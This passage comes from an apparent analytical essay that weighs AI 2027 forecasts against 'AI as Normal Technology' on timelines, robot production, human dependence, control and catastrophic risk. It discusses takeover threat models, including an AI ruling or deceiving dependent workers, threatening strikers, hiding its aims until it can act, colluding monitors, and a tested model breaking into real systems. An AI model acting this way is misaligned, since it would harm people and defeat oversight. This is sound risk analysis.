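| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
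| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Kokotajlo's latest date was December 2030, which he gave in January 2026. Three months later, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he and Lifland moved their dates for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected.

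After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent. The highest estimate puts the median back in 2027, earlier than any of the three medians they held when the scenario came out.

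The forecast is not firm, since it moved by about three years within a year, and the biggest reason for the latest move was a report with most of its best evidence redacted. Still, METR's finding surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that result a chance of less than 4 per cent.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found quantitative progress at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted, and in August the AI Futures Project raised this estimate to 70 to 90 per cent. The predictions that missed were mostly about social developments. China had not merged its AI companies' efforts into one national project, which the scenario predicted by mid-2026, and the survey used to track public attention to AI showed no progress. Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed the same pattern in Kokotajlo's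 2021 forecast. The pattern is relevant to the third step of Alexander's argument, which is largely a prediction about what people would do.

### Forecasting and persuasion

The essay made two testable predictions. AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people worked in teams with simple software. It also would not outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people are already close to the limit in both areas, because so much of the remaining error is due to chance. They say that a large amount of computation gives a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting.

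Alexander sees no reason for the limit on forecasting accuracy to be at the human level. He argues that someone writing in 1980 would have set it at the level of professional pundits, and someone in 2010 at the level of the "superforecasters" identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Teams and better statistics then improved on both. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability was never fixed, because it depends on training and tools, including AI.

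That reply makes the prediction harder to test. A fair test would compare AI with a trained team, because beating untrained people would not refute the prediction. The testers would also have to decide which tools the team could use. The essay mentions simple automated tools, whereas the guide says that advances in AI can improve both sides of the comparison. If the team could consult the AI it was competing against, it could copy the AI's answers, so the AI could hardly ever outperform the team.

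Even if AI clearly beat human experts at forecasting, we would learn little about diffusion. A ministry or bank could get better forecasts from software, but they would have no effect until someone changed a decision because of them.

Persuasion is harder to test, since an experimenter would have to talk people into harming themselves. It also matters more to the argument. If AI cannot persuade people better than trained humans can, a lab's superintelligence would have one less way to remove the remaining obstacles. But it might not need to be that persuasive to convince officials that cutting red tape is in their interest.

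### Scientific discovery

Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. They did not say how much of the work an AI would have to do alone. Anthropic's agents designed every experiment in the study of weak supervisors, which might count if the AI only has to find the answer, but would not if it must also come up with the question.

In his July keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity, such as finding a surprising connection between unrelated fields. He allowed for a few exceptions in narrow domains, such as the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He offered this as a hypothesis and asked for evidence. Mathematics is an awkward test because a highly creative proof would still fit his other claim, that AI does best where someone can check the answer.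 A computer can check a formal proof line by line, without involving patients, customers or a regulator.

For the same reason, a mathematical discovery by AI shows very little about diffusion. A company that schedules deliveries or designs chips gains nothing from a new algorithm until someone turns it into a program that beats existing ones on problems as large as the company's own. Discoveries that a computer can check matter more for self-improvement, because a lab can use its own computers to test many ideas for faster training, often within hours.

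## Whether slow spread keeps AI dependent on humans and makes takeover less likely

Even if AI spreads through the economy as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, it could still take over. The argument that slow spread protects people assumes both that AI will need human workers for a long time and that this need makes it less likely to take over. Either assumption could be true without the other. For example, an AI might depend on human labor for fifty years and rule the people doing that work for most of that time.

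Narayanan and Kapoor infer from slow spread that human work will continue, but not that AI will be safe. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they explain that they base their forecast about jobs on slow diffusion, and their argument about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. An attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change how it works, and so could a misaligned AI that can reach other people's computers.

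Some readers accept only the economic half of the thesis. The journalist Derek Thompson thinks it fits much of the evidence, since American unemployment was still under 5 per cent three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. But he thinks the dangers of AI justify extraordinary action by governments. *AI is not normal technology* agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about benchmarks and slow diffusion but rejects the label "normal".

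The safety case in "AI as Normal Technology" draws on slow adoption in one place. The essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that organisations give an AI system consequential work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. This protection comes from people's caution and would work just as well if the AI didn't need human labor.

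### How long AI would need human workers

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that humans will outperform AI in many jobs for at least fifty years, but this does not show that AI will depend on people for that long. To survive without humans, an AI would need machines that could run power stations, make chips and carry out repairs, but not good robot nurses or lawyers. The machines would only have to do the work well enough, even if people could do it better. Conversely, a single step in chipmaking that no machine could do would keep the AI dependent even if it had automated nearly everything else.

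"AI as Normal Technology" describes a future in which many jobs consist of telling AI systems what to do and overseeing the results. These jobs would not make AI dependent on humans, because the work serves to keep people in charge and a misaligned AI would be better off without it.

Physical work is better evidence that AI will depend on humans for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who besides driving inspect and repair their trucks, secure the load, deal with customers and sometimes unload the freight. Levy expects machines to take over these tasks much later than highway driving. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Such knowledge seems likely to matter in a chip factory, where small details of the process can ruin the product.

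Kokotajlo argues the opposite in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He expects that labs with a superintelligence could afford to buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them to make robots. Most would be non-humanoid, including mining and construction machines, vehicles and factory equipment, which would help build more factories.

His estimate of the speed starts from the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making aircraft and output grew by orders of magnitude. He guesses that superintelligent managers could go about five times faster. He reasons that Elon Musk builds up industries perhaps twice as fast as other leading industrialists, so human managers have not reached any natural limit, and a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. When his interviewer raised regulation and lobbying, he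 said he expected them to slow things down "enormously", which is why the change takes a whole year in *AI 2027*. He also thinks the wartime comparison already accounts for most such obstacles, because wartime planners faced them too.

The wartime record makes rapid conversion believable, but the factor of five is a guess based on another guess. Better management can remove delays caused by bad planning, but it helps much less when a machine tool takes months to build or a robot hand wears out after a few weeks. American factories also knew how to build aircraft before they mass-produced them, while nobody yet has a robot that can do most of what a factory worker does. Kokotajlo points out that grass doubles in a few weeks and algae in a few hours, so physics allows a robot economy to grow very fast, but a robot economy would have to manufacture chips, which plants don't need to grow.

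Robot production is far below what the scenario requires. Factories worldwide installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and most of those were built for a narrow range of tasks. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, production reaches a million units a month by mid-2028. That is more than twenty times the 2024 rate, although their figure includes specialised factory equipment.

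Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* records a debate between Ajeya Cotra and a more sceptical speaker, who thinks humanoid robots are nowhere near good enough to replace people. Once a working prototype exists, the sceptic expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. The sceptic compares this to Waymo, which has working driverless cars but still needs years to replace most taxis. Even this forecast assumes fast growth, because going from one robot to a billion in that time takes about thirty doublings, or one every four to eight months on average. The main disagreement may therefore be about when a good prototype will exist.

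How long AI would need human labor depends heavily on how fast the number of robot workers grows. Suppose a million capable robot workers already exist and AI would need a billion to replace human labor. That thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

| Time for the number of robots to double | Time to reach a billion |
|---|---|
| Six months | 5 years |
| One year | 10 years |
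| Five years | 50 years |

If the number of robots grew by 50 per cent a year, as Waymo's California rides recently did, it would reach a billion in about 17 years. But an AI might not need a billion robots just to keep itself running. If 32 million were enough, the number would have to double only five times instead of ten, and every time in the table would be halved.

Slow diffusion makes it more likely that AI will depend on humans for a long time, but does not guarantee it. Offices and hospitals could take decades to reorganise while one heavily funded industry builds robots. Dependence could last fifty years only if robots remained poor at physical work for most of that time, or if governments and firms limited robot production.

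### Whether dependence protects people

As long as an AI needs people to run its power stations and chip factories, it has a reason to keep them alive, and they have leverage over it because they can stop work. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says the earliest a misaligned AI might move against humans is 2030, after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

Dependence on humans protects much better against extinction than against takeover. An AI that relied on human workers would soon run out of electricity if it killed them, but it could still rule them, as kings and dictators have always ruled the farmers, soldiers and clerks they depended on. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting these is speculative. This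 is a reason to doubt the worst outcomes, but an AI might need much less empowerment to gain decisive political power.

Leverage also helps only if people know they should use it. Kokotajlo describes a scenario in his 80,000 Hours interview in which AI companies at first pay millions of people to build factories, and a superintelligence watches through their phones and tells unskilled workers where each part goes. Most workers would think they had an ordinary job with good wages. A worker who suspected the AI was misaligned would have to persuade enough others to give up their pay at the same time. The AI could offer more money, lie about what the factory was for or threaten anyone who organised a strike.

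An AI might also gain political control before work is automated. In a later interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), Kokotajlo contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a president could hardly use to become dictator at home. He expects superintelligence to be effective at everything, "including internal political struggles". If an AI controlled a government, it could use the police and tax system to keep people working. Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt that an AI could gain such control, since they do not expect AI to be much better than trained people at persuasion. But an AI might gain influence by giving officials advice good enough that they come to rely on it, without persuading anyone to act against their own interests.

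Suppose AI depends on people for *d* years, and the yearly chance of takeover is *a* during that time and *b* afterwards. The chance of a takeover within 30 years is then 1 − (1 − a)^d × (1 − b)^(30 − d).

| Yearly risk while dependent | Yearly risk afterwards | Total if dependence lasts 5 years | Total if it lasts 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 41% | 20% |
| 1.5% | 2% | 44% | 38% |
| 2% | 2% | 45% | 45% |

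Another twenty years of AI's dependence on humans would halve the total risk of takeover if dependence cuts the yearly risk to a quarter, but would make no difference if it leaves the yearly risk unchanged. Anyone arguing that slow diffusion makes AI safer therefore has to show both that dependence will last and that it lowers the risk.

The formula doesn't account for an AI that waits until it no longer depends on humans. Suppose the chance of takeover is zero while AI depends on humans, but 30 per cent as soon as that dependence ends. The total chance is then 30 per cent whether dependence ends after five years or 25. The extra 20 years help only if people use them to lower that figure, for example by learning how to give AI systems the aims that people intend.

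Kokotajlo's team proposed a way to use the time in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox also cover. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to prevent AI research from accelerating out of control, make that research public, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo is not sure that even a decade would be enough to solve alignment, and puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent if the plan is carried out. Delay could also make matters worse, because if the agreement collapsed, the countries would resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. The plan therefore requires them to destroy the data centres built in the meantime.

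Plan A slows AI research and spreads the results widely. The opposite could also happen, with research racing ahead inside a few labs while diffusion elsewhere stays slow. Kokotajlo thinks it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last. Both teams agree in their Asterisk statement that diffusion is generally good, partly because people learn AI's strengths and weaknesses by using it. Slow diffusion may therefore give people more time but leave them with less experience of using AI.

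### Power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their own safety case by distinguishing intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but think people can stop those capabilities from turning into dangerous power. Those who fear superintelligence mostly think nobody could prevent this, so they try to ensure that a powerful AI has good aims.

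In his AI Futures Project reply, Alexander calls the criticism of "intelligence" as a concept confusing. He compares it to a partly joking paper which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because nobody can say whether length, weight or volume is the right measure of size. A jumbo jet is larger than a person by all three measures, and he is right that a concept can be vague in close cases and clear in extreme ones. But intelligence is still distinct from power, since a brilliant AI with no access to anything could do very little. The two teams disagree about how easily such an AI would gain access.

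Narayanan and Kapoor propose limiting what each AI system can access, monitoring it while it runs, and stopping it automatically if it crosses a set boundary. They do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

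"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that markets will help, because a poorly controlled AI will make too many costly mistakes to be worth using. This is plausible for an AI that fails openly. But a misaligned AI that did excellent work while it waited for an opportunity would not make the mistakes that would lead its owner to stop using it, and each success would give the owner a reason to grant it more access.

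Narayanan and Kapoor call this possibility deceptive alignment and treat it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a system's internal workings, use other AI to detect deception, and rely on several layers of defence so that no single failure is fatal. Kokotajlo answers in Rodriguez and Cox that developers cannot learn from a failure they never see, and that an AI that understands its situation might conceal its aims until it no longer needs to. Both arguments depend on whether detection methods will improve faster than the ability to deceive, and neither team can yet show whether they will.

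Alexander values control while AI is still close to human level because it gives people time to find something better. In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. He thinks control would do little against a far more capable AI, just as a good password would do little against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still check whether their staff are loyal. He adds that AI defenders are no use if they are also misaligned, because they might make a deal with the attacker.

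In a joint statement, the two teams agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no system should have enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. The *AI 2027* team expects other methods of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to become superhuman in that sense, so their confidence in control depends on their forecast of what AI will be able to do. Someone who accepts their account of slow diffusion but expects much more capable AI needs another reason to be confident in control.

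### Whether the risk is "speculative"

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold, so more observation would not remove much of it.

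Alexander objects that the two cases differ only in degree. A quarter of forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16 per cent and another quarter put it above 40 per cent, so that risk has no agreed probability either. He also recalls that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the possibility of a Covid pandemic because it still depended on unproven assumptions.

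His second point is better. An asteroid that might miss is still worth tracking, and a risk that may be zero may also be large. Narayanan and Kapoor do support research to find out which. But their category works best when we will learn the answer before the danger arrives, as we did with YR4. If an AI can hide its aims until it no longer depends on humans, we may find out too late to act.

### Security incidents in 2026

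People outside an AI company can respond only to incidents they hear about. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and argues that the European Union's requirement that companies report such incidents has important limits. It cites a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal as further examples of the risk that companies will underreport.

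A break-in could also start inside a lab, before the company releases the model. Suppose a lab tests how well a model can break into computers, tells it that the targets are simulated, and connects it to the internet by mistake. The model might then enter a real company's system while doing what the test asked. This would be weak evidence that AI was plotting against people, but stronger evidence about how well people can control it. A simple limit on access would have prevented the break-in, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that such limits are worth having, but the lab would have failed to set it up correctly. In their argument about gradual adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that a system must be shown to work where mistakes do little harm before it can affect anything important. In this case, the test itself would give the model access to real systems.

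Slow diffusion offers little protection against a model that can break into other computers from inside a lab, because this would require no robots and no change in how hospitals or banks use AI. But breaking into a computer takes far less ability than running a power station, and the model would still need people to maintain its hardware.

In the interview Rodriguez and Cox published, Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why developers could not just fix each failure as it appeared, as she expected OpenAI to do after the Hugging Face incident. He answered that some failures could be hidden and that many changes were still to come before superintelligence. New designs and training runs might force developers to stop and redo their work several times, and the delays would add up.

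In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. They noted that programs for finding software flaws had outperformed unaided humans for years, and that defenders had learned to use them, though with some difficulty. They want governments to fund the same kind of testing in places that cannot afford it. They said the US government had done little of this, and had taken no concrete action even on the transparency and auditing rules that both teams support.
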